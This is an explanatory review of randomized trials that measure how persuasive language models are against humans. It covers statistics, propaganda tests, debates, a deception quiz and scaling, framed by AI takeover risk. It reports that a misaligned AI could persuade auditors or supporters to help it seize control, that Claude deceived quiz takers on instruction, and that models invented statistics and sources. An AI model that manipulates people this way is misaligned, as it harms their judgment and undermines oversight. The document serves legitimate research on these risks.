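# AI and human persuasiveness in experiments, and what the results mean for takeover risk

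## How persuasion is measured in an experiment

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can try to change people's minds in conversation. Since 2023 researchers have run randomized trials to measure how well the models do this and whether they do it better than people. The results matter to advertisers and political campaigns, and also to AI safety. Some researchers fear that a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could persuade people to help it take over. It might need mass support or only a few well-placed people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, mention the people who audit AI systems as possible targets. Researchers can't stage an AI takeover to see whether it would work, so persuasion trials are the nearest thing to a test. How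 much they tell us about this risk depends on what they measure.

### A trial from start to finish

Most of these trials are survey experiments, randomized studies in which volunteers read something or have a conversation and then answer questions. The volunteers usually come from crowd-working websites such as Prolific, where people sign up to take part in research for money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited adults fluent in English and paid them about £12 an hour.

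In a persuasion experiment, the persuader is the human or AI who tries to change a view, and the persuadee is the person whose view the researchers measure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical procedure. Each participant passed a short writing test, received a randomly chosen political issue, and rated three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the participant either to talk with a language model instructed to argue for one side or to a comparison group that had no such conversation. The conversations lasted two to ten exchanges. Afterwards, participants rated the same three statements again, and the researchers explained the purpose of the study.

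Random assignment lets the researchers attribute the difference in opinion to the conversation. If they had instead compared people who chose to discuss immigration with a chatbot to people who did not, the first group might have been more curious, younger, or already wavering, and any of these traits could produce a gap in opinion without any persuasion. Random assignment does not depend on such traits, including those nobody recorded, so with enough people the two groups contain about the same mix. According to *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who study governance, differences between the groups then show the effect of the treatment plus some random noise.

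A person's ratings can change between the start and end of a talk even without persuasion, because people answer a repeated question slightly differently and some get tired or bored. Many trials therefore give the comparison group a control conversation, a chat of similar length on a neutral topic. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used a non-political chat with ChatGPT-4o. The effects of typing for ten minutes and answering twice occur in both groups, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes them.

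Dropout can bias a comparison between randomized groups. If opponents of the AI's position get annoyed and quit partway through the conversation, the people who remain will look more persuaded than the full group was. In each of four studies by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5.0% of persuadees quit partway through, and in two of the studies the rate differed between groups. The researchers therefore recalculated the AI's lead over human persuaders under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, and the lead stayed above zero.

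A trial also produces many numbers, and a researcher who searches them can usually find one that makes the results look good. Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, the team files a dated plan on a public site with its hypotheses, main outcome and method of analysis, so readers can later check the paper against the plan. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues preregistered all four experiments, but not the follow-up survey they sent months later.

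### One result, several numbers

An invented trial shows how the same result can be expressed in very different ways. A thousand volunteers rate a proposal to build more nuclear power stations. Half then talk with an AI that argues for the proposal, and the other half have a control conversation. Both groups start with an average rating of 40. Afterwards the AI group averages 51 and the control group 41. In each group the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, which means about two thirds of people are within 25 points of the average. Each group also includes 300 opponents, people who began below 50. Of these, 90 in the AI group and 30 in the control group finish above 50. A month later the researchers contact everyone again. Among the people who reply, the gap between the groups has shrunk from 10 points on the day of the conversation to 4.

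| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment effect | 51 − 41 | 10 percentage points |
| Standardized effect | 10 ÷ 25 | 0.4 standard deviations |
| Opponents converted | 90 of 300, against 30 of 300 | 30% against 10% |
| Odds ratio | (90 ÷ 210) ÷ (30 ÷ 270) | 3.9 |
| Retention after a month | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |

The treatment effect is 10 points, not 11, because the control group rose by a point without hearing any argument. This is an estimate, and a different thousand volunteers might have given 9 or 12. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation between samples, which here is √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 6.9 to 13.1. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the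 true effect. When an interval includes zero, researchers cannot rule out that the conversation had no effect.

Most teams tighten the interval by taking each person's starting point into account. They fit an equation of this form:

final rating = a + b × starting rating + τ × (1 for the AI group, 0 for the control group) + error

The treatment effect is τ. Starting ratings predict final ratings well, so accounting for them leaves less unexplained spread. If that spread falls from 25 points to 15 in the invented trial, the confidence interval for τ narrows to between 8.1 and 11.9 with the same number of volunteers.

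The same result could accurately be described as an AI moving opinion by ten points on a hundred-point scale, or as an AI tripling the rate at which opponents changed sides. These sound like different findings because percentage points can count either steps on a rating scale or people in a hundred. Someone who goes from 10 to 30 on the scale has moved a long way but is still an opponent, while someone who goes from 48 to 52 has hardly moved but counts as a convert. The number of converts a ten-point shift yields therefore depends on how many people started near the middle.

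A "point" of persuasion can mean different things in different trials, and even within one trial. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked three questions about immigration on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Conversations with their chatbot raised the average of the three by 0.363 scale points. A five-point scale has four steps, so this is about 9 points out of 100. On one of the questions, whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, the share of supporters rose by about 13 percentage points. In a donation experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the people being persuaded could give away part of a £1 bonus, so one percentage point meant one penny per person.

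Reporting effects in standard deviations makes different scales easier to compare, but the same shift in points gives a smaller effect when answers are more spread out. Ten points is 0.4 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 25, but 0.29 on a polarized question, where answers pile up at both ends and the standard deviation is perhaps 35. Odds ratios are hard to interpret without the starting rate. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. An odds ratio of 3.9 raises a conversion rate of 10% to 30%, 50% to about 80%, and 1% to just under 4%. Without the starting rate, a reader cannot tell how many people changed sides.

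To average several trials, researchers therefore have to convert the results to a common scale. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, converted 12 estimates from seven studies into Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a small-sample correction that is negligible with a thousand people. For yes-or-no outcomes, statisticians often approximate a standardized effect by multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55.

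Converting effects to the same scale does not make them comparable if they come from different groups of people. In the invented trial, the formula converts the odds ratio of 3.9 to 0.74 standard deviations, nearly twice the 0.4 in the table, because the odds ratio describes only opponents. Opponents' ratings vary less than those of all participants, and opponents may also shift more. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the average condition shifted all participants by 9.4 points and those who initially disagreed by 15.2.

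Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later follow-up. Because it is a ratio, a weak persuader can have high retention. One that moves people by 3 points and has 2 left after a month retains 67%, compared with 40% in the invented trial. But the remaining change is half as large. The calculation also has to use the same people at both dates, because those who answer the second survey may have reacted differently to the conversation from those who don't.

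### Compared with what

A claim that an AI was persuasive can rest on any of three comparisons, and reports of these trials often shift from one to another. The simplest compares the AI with no persuasion at all, as in the invented trial. This shows whether talking with the AI has any effect, but not whether the AI is more persuasive than a leaflet or a neighbour.

The same experiment can give different figures depending on the baseline. In one part of their work, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited ordinary Prolific users as persuaders. They moved opinion 4.7 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it a further 8.2 points. The AI's effect was therefore about 13 points against the control and 8 against the humans, or nearly three times the human effect. Relative figures can make a small gap look large. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation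 with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a static message that people read once, a difference of 2.94 points.

Control groups differ between experiments. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had their control group turn over information cards that favoured one side. The measured effect is therefore how much more the AI persuaded people than the cards did. It would probably have been larger if the control group had been given a neutral chat instead.

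Comparing a chatbot with another format, such as an advertisement, can help a campaign decide how to spend its money. Chen and colleagues tested their chatbot against a three-minute video of a teacher, and later against campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. They call the videos the "human persuasion" condition, which could suggest that the chatbot argued against people. But the persuader, the medium, and the time and effort the audience put in all differed between the conditions. A tie between a chat and a video therefore does not show how a person typing in the same chat window would have done.

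To compare an AI's persuasiveness with a human's, the human has to work in the same format. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues matched persuadees live with either a human or an AI, did not tell them which they had, and disabled copy and paste so that nobody could paste in machine-written text. Even then, the result holds only for the humans in the trial, and random website users are much easier to beat than people who argue for a living.

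### Persuasion, manipulation and action

A treatment effect measures how much a persuader moved people, but not how. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them to get around that scrutiny (Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*).

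Akbulut and colleagues draw the same boundary but use different terms. They define manipulation as harmful persuasion that deliberately circumvents a person's capacity to reason, and they call the benign kind rational persuasion. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion and nudging are not manipulation, because coercion removes options and nudging rearranges them. The team also separates two kinds of harm. A manipulative attempt wrongs its target even if it fails, while harm in the outcome depends on whether the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that is bad for them. The team therefore counted manipulative cues in the AI's messages separately from the change in people's views. They call that change "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments and tricks can both contribute to it. A rating scale measures the size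 of the change but not whether accurate evidence or invented statistics caused it.

Which outcome the researchers measure matters as much. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), distinguishes beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions. A belief is something a person accepts as true, such as that a government staged an attack. An attitude is a stance for or against something, such as a tax. An intention is a plan to act, and an action is something a person does, such as signing, donating or voting. Hypothetical intentions can be poor predictors of real behaviour, so Noels and colleagues give more weight to choices that researchers observe or that cost people money. They give least weight to ratings of how convincing a message seemed, because a reader can admire an argument without changing their opinion. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI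 for this reason, because it judged the political persuasiveness of its o1 model mainly by raters' impressions.

A large effect on attitudes does not guarantee a large effect on actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* and found them uncorrelated across their experimental conditions. The conversations that taught people the most also changed attitudes the most, but they did not get the most people to act. This matters for takeover risk because an AI seeking human helpers would need them to act.

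### Two standing doubts

Volunteers may say what they think the researchers want to hear. The psychologist Martin Orne raised the problem in 1962, arguing that participants try to be "good subjects" by guessing the hypothesis and acting to confirm it. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) explains why paid online volunteers seem especially prone to this. Many have taken part in many studies, and their pay and access to future studies depend on researchers approving their work. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) describes the behaviour as a misguided attempt to please the experimenter. In a persuasion trial the hypothesis is easy to guess, since participants hear a stranger argue for one side and then answer the same question again. A neutral control conversation does not solve the problem, because only the group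 that hears the argument gets this clue to the hypothesis.

The other doubt is whether people would give a message the same attention outside an experiment. Following the political scientist John Zaller, Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps: a person must receive a message before accepting it. A survey experiment pays people to complete the first step. Chen and colleagues required participants to watch the video and told them to watch carefully, but few people watch advertisements that way at home. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median guess was 14%, and the guesses ranged from 1% to 60%. A conversation takes more effort than a video, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say it is unclear how far people would sustain a demanding political discussion with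 an AI outside a survey.

Later evidence on both doubts comes from follow-up surveys, experiments in which researchers tell participants the hypothesis, and trials among people using the internet as they normally would.

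## Early tests of AI against ordinary people, 2023 to 2025

The first studies of language models as persuaders, published between 2023 and 2025, mostly compared them with ordinary people who volunteered to write a short text or argue in a chat window for a modest payment. Most found the models about as persuasive as the humans. The trials used GPT-3 in 2021 and 2022, GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024, and then a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. All of these models are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model can do. The studies' designs remain relevant, as do some of their questions, such as whether a model is more persuasive when it knows who it is talking to, and whether it can persuade people of a falsehood as easily as a truth.

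### Written messages

Static messages came first because they are easy to test. Researchers can collect all the texts in advance and hand them out at random. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) at Stanford report three preregistered survey experiments, run on 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. One was about a total ban on smoking in public places. The team collected 50 persuasive messages of about 200 words from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They gave the same request to people who already supported the ban, promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message, and collected 50 more. Each reader rated the ban on a scale from 0 to 100, read one message, and rated it again. A control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing.

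GPT-3's messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points more than the control text did, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. On a ban on assault weapons, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. The remaining experiment, which had no human writers, tested AI messages on four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, and found an effect of 3.2 points. A trial can find no significant difference simply because it is too small to detect one, so the team also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In both comparisons between GPT-3 and the human writers, the data were more than 20 times as probable under the hypothesis of no difference as under the alternative.

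These small average effects varied between groups. In exploratory analyses, strong Democrats moved about five points more than strong Republicans in response to the AI messages on smoking and guns. People who already leaned towards a policy also moved more than people who opposed it, so part of GPT-3's effect was to strengthen existing support. About 94% of GPT-3's readers thought a human had written the text, the same share as among readers of the human-written messages.

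Beliefs about obscure facts seem to be much easier to change than policy attitudes. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six real articles from covert Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns. They gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating each article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated topics as style examples, and kept three generated articles per topic. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two topics and, for the other four, said whether they agreed with the main claim without first reading an article. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

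Among people who read nothing, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions. GPT-3 therefore raised agreement by 19 percentage points, but it shifted policy support by only about 3 points in the study by Bai and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because Goldstein and colleagues counted people who agreed, while Bai and colleagues averaged ratings on a scale. The rest probably reflects the subject. Few Americans have a settled opinion about Saudi funding for a border wall, so a single article may be all they know about it.

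Goldstein and colleagues also tested how much a human editor would add. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, no longer significantly below the real propaganda. Cleaner English in the prompt brought agreement to 46.4%. Combining the better prompt with the best of the three articles on each topic raised it to 52.7%, above the real propaganda. This last figure is generous because the team picked the best articles using the same survey answers that it then averaged, so an article that happened to draw agreeable readers counted as a good one. A propagandist would have to pick articles using one audience and show them to another, and would probably get a smaller gain. Bai and colleagues came closer to this by having people pick the most promising of five AI messages before any reader saw them. The picked messages did about 0.9 points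 better than unpicked ones, a gain of borderline statistical significance.

Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, published in April 2024, tested whether newer models persuade better than older ones, which neither team above had set out to learn. It covered five versions of the company's model Claude over three generations. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side. Models and human volunteers wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim, and the most persuasive human received a bonus. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it. In all, 3,832 people took part.

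Each generation of models shifted opinion more than the one before, among both the small, cheap models and the large ones. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model at the time, scored below the human writers, but the difference was within the margin of error. Most readers of either human or AI arguments moved one step on the rating scale or not at all. The Anthropic team gave each model four prompts, and the most effective overall was the one that let it invent facts, statistics and sources. The team also tried using models instead of people to rate the arguments, but the models' ratings agreed poorly with the changes in human opinion.

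Anthropic's control condition makes the ranking of the models more trustworthy than the size of the effects. The control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and as expected did not change their minds. People are sure of such facts, but on a vague question about space ethics, some would answer differently the second time whatever they had read. This control cannot measure that drift. The drift should be about the same for every model, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

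The human writers in these trials were amateurs, apart from the propagandists. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight American political consultants to write messages of under 200 words on vaccine mandates, the deportation of immigrants, and whether American elections are rigged. The consultants wrote three messages for each side of each issue, and GPT-4 wrote messages of similar length. The 4,955 participants, about half Republicans and half Democrats, then read one message per issue, while a control group read none.

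GPT-4's messages moved opinion 3.0 points further than the consultants' when they argued for a position and 2.4 points further when they argued against one. GPT-4's lead was 4.1 points on messages claiming that elections are rigged, 3.4 on messages in favour of deportations, and 6.3 on messages against vaccine mandates. On the opposite sides of those three issues, GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well. All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, so they did not obviously put in less effort, but people may argue badly for views they reject. The fairest comparison is therefore on left-leaning messages, where GPT-4 did about as well as the consultants.

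The consultants also wrote under unusual conditions, without the weeks of teamwork a campaign might put in and in a format they may seldom use. The trial therefore did not settle how AI compares with professionals. Researchers returned to that question in 2026, comparing AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in live conversation.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 would be more persuasive if it impersonated someone from the reader's own party. They told it to write in the language of a partisan Democrat or Republican without naming the party. When the impersonated party matched the reader's, messages arguing for a position did about 1.2 points better than ordinary GPT-4 messages, and messages arguing against one did about 1.3 points worse. Neither difference was significant. Readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time, so the impersonation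 may have been too weak to test the idea properly.

### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested persuasion in live debates, where participants could answer objections. They built a website where people debated a randomly chosen proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and recruited 900 Americans on Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. Each person rated the proposition from 1 to 5, was randomly assigned a side, debated for ten minutes (four for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions), and then rated the proposition again.

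The experiment combined two kinds of opponent, two levels of information and three groups of topics into twelve conditions, with 50 debates in each. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The topics were grouped by how strongly people feel about them. The 600 debates needed 900 people because half of the debates were between two participants.

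Because ratings were on a scale of five ordered steps, the team analysed odds instead of averages. For each step, they calculated the odds that a person's final rating was above that step, meaning closer to the opponent's side, and compared these odds between people who had debated different opponents. The baseline was a debate with a human who had no personal data about the participant. The last column of the table below converts each change in odds into a more intuitive number.

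| Opponent | Change in odds of agreeing more (95% interval) | Wins against the baseline, ties excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) | 54.9% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) | 45.7% |

The 64.4% figure follows from the 81.2% rise in the odds, which multiplies them by 1.812. Suppose one person debated GPT-4, which had their personal data, and another debated a human who had no such data. If one of the two ended up agreeing with their opponent more than the other did, the odds are 1.812 to 1 that it was the person who debated GPT-4. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive opponent in 1.812 ÷ (1.812 + 1) = 64.4% of such pairs. The same calculation converts the confidence interval to a range of 56% to 72%.

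The 64.4% is the share of pairs in which GPT-4 came out ahead, excluding ties, which are common on a five-step scale. If 30% of pairs tied, for example, GPT-4 would come out ahead in about 45% of all pairs and the human in about 25%. Two equally good persuaders would each score 50% on this measure. The figure does not measure how many people changed their minds.

The human baseline was also low, because people who debated a human tended to finish closer to the side they had argued themselves. The same was true in every other condition except GPT-4 with personal data. Earlier research had found that expressing a position can harden it, and participants here spent ten minutes doing so. In a simpler analysis of average ratings, GPT-4 with personal data beat the human baseline by 0.36 of a step, about 9 points out of 100.

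Without personal data, GPT-4 did slightly better than the human baseline, but the interval easily includes no difference. GPT-4 beat the humans significantly only when it had personal data, but showing that the data made it more persuasive requires comparing the two versions directly. The original article reported a significant difference between them, with a P value of 0.04, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur by chance only 4% of the time if the data made no difference. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). In the corrected analysis, personal data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07.

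The trial's results are therefore compatible with either a large benefit from personal data or none. Other evidence suggests the benefit is small. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that AI messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues later found that personalization mattered less than how developers train and instruct a model.

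GPT-4 may also have succeeded partly because its opponents were weak. Participants received a flat fee of about $3 with no bonus for persuading anyone, and they often had to defend positions they did not hold. To check whether the assigned positions mattered, Salvi and colleagues looked only at opponents who argued for what they already believed. GPT-4 with personal data still did better, but there were so few of these debates that the interval ran from +6% to +367%. On the topics people felt most strongly about, its advantage was not statistically significant.

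About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI. People who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards the opponent's side than people who thought it was human, but the experiment did not randomize this belief. Some may have found it easier to concede to a machine, while others may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. Controlling for the belief lowered GPT-4's advantage only from 81.2% to 70.2%, so the belief does not explain most of it.

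### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Opinions have no correct answers, so a change in someone's rating does not show whether the persuader left them better or worse informed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a quiz. Many people know the study from its first version, under Philipp Schoenegger's name. Of 1,242 people recruited through Prolific, 888 took the quiz, which had ten questions with two possible answers each. Some questions were trivia, some included a false but familiar-sounding option, and some asked for forecasts, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a given day. One group worked alone, while the others could chat about each question with a persuader, who was either one of the remaining 354 participants or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

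For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. Both therefore had a reason to try, which addresses one objection to the debate trial. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its advice might not help them.

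| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right option | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy more than the paid humans did when arguing for correct answers, and lowered it more when arguing for wrong ones. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for human persuaders. These compliance rates include people who would have picked that answer anyway, so the changes in accuracy are a better measure of influence. Someone who already gets 70% right can gain at most 30 points from good advice but can lose 70 from bad advice, which may partly explain why Claude's harmful effect was larger than its helpful one.

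The deceptive half of the experiment also tested whether a commercial model would mislead people when instructed to. The prompt described the exercise as a role-playing game that the other person had agreed to, said that lying was acceptable, and barred Claude from admitting which side it was on. Claude complied. The description was mostly true, since quiz takers knew that the advice might be bad, but their accuracy still fell by 15 points. However, the stakes were small and the questions had no bearing on anyone's identity. People lose nothing by changing an answer about the capital of Vanuatu, so they are easier to deceive in a quiz than in politics or in a workplace where mistakes have consequences.

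Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, its compliance rate was about 13 points higher than the human persuaders'. That lead fell by about a point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth, while the human rate stayed flat. The decline was significant only where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, which suggests that they recognized the advice as bad. Their compliance with Claude then fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance barely changed after quiz takers resisted bad advice from a human persuader.

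This matters for any scenario where an AI must keep deceiving the same person, because a failed lie can reduce the AI's influence over later answers. But in the quiz, the persuader argued for the wrong option on about half the questions. An adviser that lied once in a hundred answers would give people far fewer chances to notice, and the quiz results don't show how much trust it would keep.

Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The follow-up confirmed only part of the first result. Compared with people who worked alone, DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones. It beat the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers, with 34.7% compliance against 28.2%. The difference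 was not significant when it argued for right answers. The follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so the team compared DeepSeek with those from the first quiz on the question types that both quizzes shared. Because volunteers were not randomly assigned between the two quizzes, any difference between the groups could distort this comparison.

One possible reason Claude did better than paid humans is that it wrote more. In a typical chat about one question, Claude wrote 70 words and a human persuader wrote 14. Another is the conviction it expressed, which the team measured by counting hedges such as "maybe" and maximizers such as "completely" and "definitely". Psychologists describe a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a confident speaker is knowledgeable.

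The team compared these explanations using mediation analysis, which splits a difference between groups into parts explained by measured features and a remainder. Claude used more maximizers than the humans did, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used more of them. Multiplying the strengths of these two links attributes about 1.5 points of compliance to maximizers, out of a total gap of about 8. When the team analyzed all the features together, only the part explained by maximizers was statistically significant. Length had a larger estimated share, 4.8 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so it could explain most of the gap or none of it.

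The evidence that conviction made Claude persuasive is therefore suggestive at best. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to sound certain, and maximizers may accompany some other feature of Claude's writing that persuaded people. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude and persuaded less. Conviction does fit the decline over the ten questions, because earlier research had found that confident speakers can lose their extra credibility once listeners learn they were wrong.

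### An average of seven studies

By mid-2025 the published comparisons had mixed results, and Hölbling and colleagues combined results from some of them. They searched for trials up to 22 May 2025 that directly compared a language model with human persuaders or human-written texts. Seven studies qualified, with 17,422 participants. These included the trials by Bai and colleagues, Goldstein and colleagues, Salvi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, but not Anthropic's comparison or the test against consultants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 25, this is half a point, with a plausible range from about one point behind humans to two points ahead.

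The studies' results varied widely around that average, and chance differences between samples would explain only an estimated 24% of the variation (I² = 76%). Hölbling and colleagues tested whether three features of the trials explained the rest: the AI model, the topic, and whether the AI sent one message or held a conversation. None made a significant difference when tested alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In the combined analysis, AI did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49 standard deviations, and better on health than on politics, by 0.22.

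These figures deserve little trust, as the team itself warns. The equation fits six numbers to twelve results, so it would probably match them closely even if the features did not matter. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 by 0.22 standard deviations, which is hard to believe, because the features overlap. All five GPT-3 results come from static messages and all three Claude results from conversations, so only GPT-4 appears in both formats. The apparent advantage of conversation therefore depends on four results from two papers, the debates by Salvi and colleagues and a trial of health stories that ChatGPT wrote.

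The equation omits some of the most likely causes of disagreement between the studies. One is the outcome the researchers measured, which was variously the share of quiz takers who chose a certain answer, agreement with a factual claim, support for a policy, or, in one vaccination study, how effective readers thought a message was. Another is what the AI was compared with. Nearly half of the participants (8,411 of 17,422) were in trials by Chen and colleagues, who compared their chatbot with videos, not with a person in the same chat. The humans in Goldstein and colleagues' study were propagandists, and those in Bai and colleagues' were volunteers hoping for a $100 prize. Because the comparisons differed so much, their average does not measure any particular human's ability to persuade.

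The pooled average does not measure any particular model's ability. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 supply five of the twelve results, and the newest model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies one at a time by year, the earliest ones slightly favoured the humans, and the running average then rose to about zero. Better models or the shift from single messages to conversation could explain the rise, because both happened at once. Either way, the old results stay in the pool and hold the average down. If GPT-3 is slightly less persuasive than human writers and a later model is slightly more persuasive, the average can show no difference even though both models differ from humans.

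Rogiers, Noels and colleagues surveyed much of the same literature without averaging the results, and concluded that these systems had frequently matched or exceeded human persuaders. The two conclusions are compatible, since a model that wins some contests and loses others can still match humans on average. Neither conclusion is enough to predict how a newer model would do against a skilled opponent. AI won such contests when researchers staged them in 2026.

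## What makes a model more persuasive

The trials that Hölbling and colleagues pooled differed in too many ways to show why one model persuades better than another. To find out, researchers have to vary the model and its instructions within the same trial. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The team varied the model's size, its post-training (the training that shapes how a model behaves in conversation), its instructions, and the information it had about the person.

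*Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a London School of Economics announcement, reports almost 77,000 participants, but the study collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. *Science* published a correction on this point in February 2026. Software assigned each conversation at random, so the comparisons are still fair, but returning participants had already learned the purpose of the research from an earlier debriefing.

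### Size

The team measured a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it on bulk text. The largest model, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 60,000 times as many as the smallest. Larger models usually also get more elaborate post-training, so the team gave ten open models, with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Any remaining trend among these ten should come from their original training.

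Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 percentage points to the treatment effect, with a 95% interval from 1.42 to 2.25. The smallest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, moved people by 1.2 points, which was not clearly different from zero, while the largest, a version of Meta's Llama, moved them by 8.7 points. Across all the models in the study, including commercial ones, the increase was 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation.

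This straight-line relationship is between persuasion and the logarithm of computation:

treatment effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(training computation)

Each tenfold increase in a model's computation adds 1.59 points of persuasion. The best commercial models of early 2025 moved people by about 10.6 points. If this trend holds, a model with 100 times their computation would move people by only another 3.2 points.

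Even this modest trend is not clear among the finished models that companies sell, where the estimated gain is 0.32 points per tenfold increase in computation, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people's views by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, which probably took about five times as much computation, moved them by 10.5, and Grok-3, with about twelve times as much, by 9.1. These multiples are rough because the companies do not publish the figures, and the paper and its supplement give estimates of GPT-4o's computation that differ by a factor of four.

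*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, compared 24 models on single messages, the most advanced being Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. The two studies mostly agree, since a straight line against a logarithm also means diminishing returns. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that size may help more in conversation than in single messages. A plausible reason is that a small model can write a passable paragraph but struggles to follow an objection and recall facts that answer it.

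### Training for persuasion

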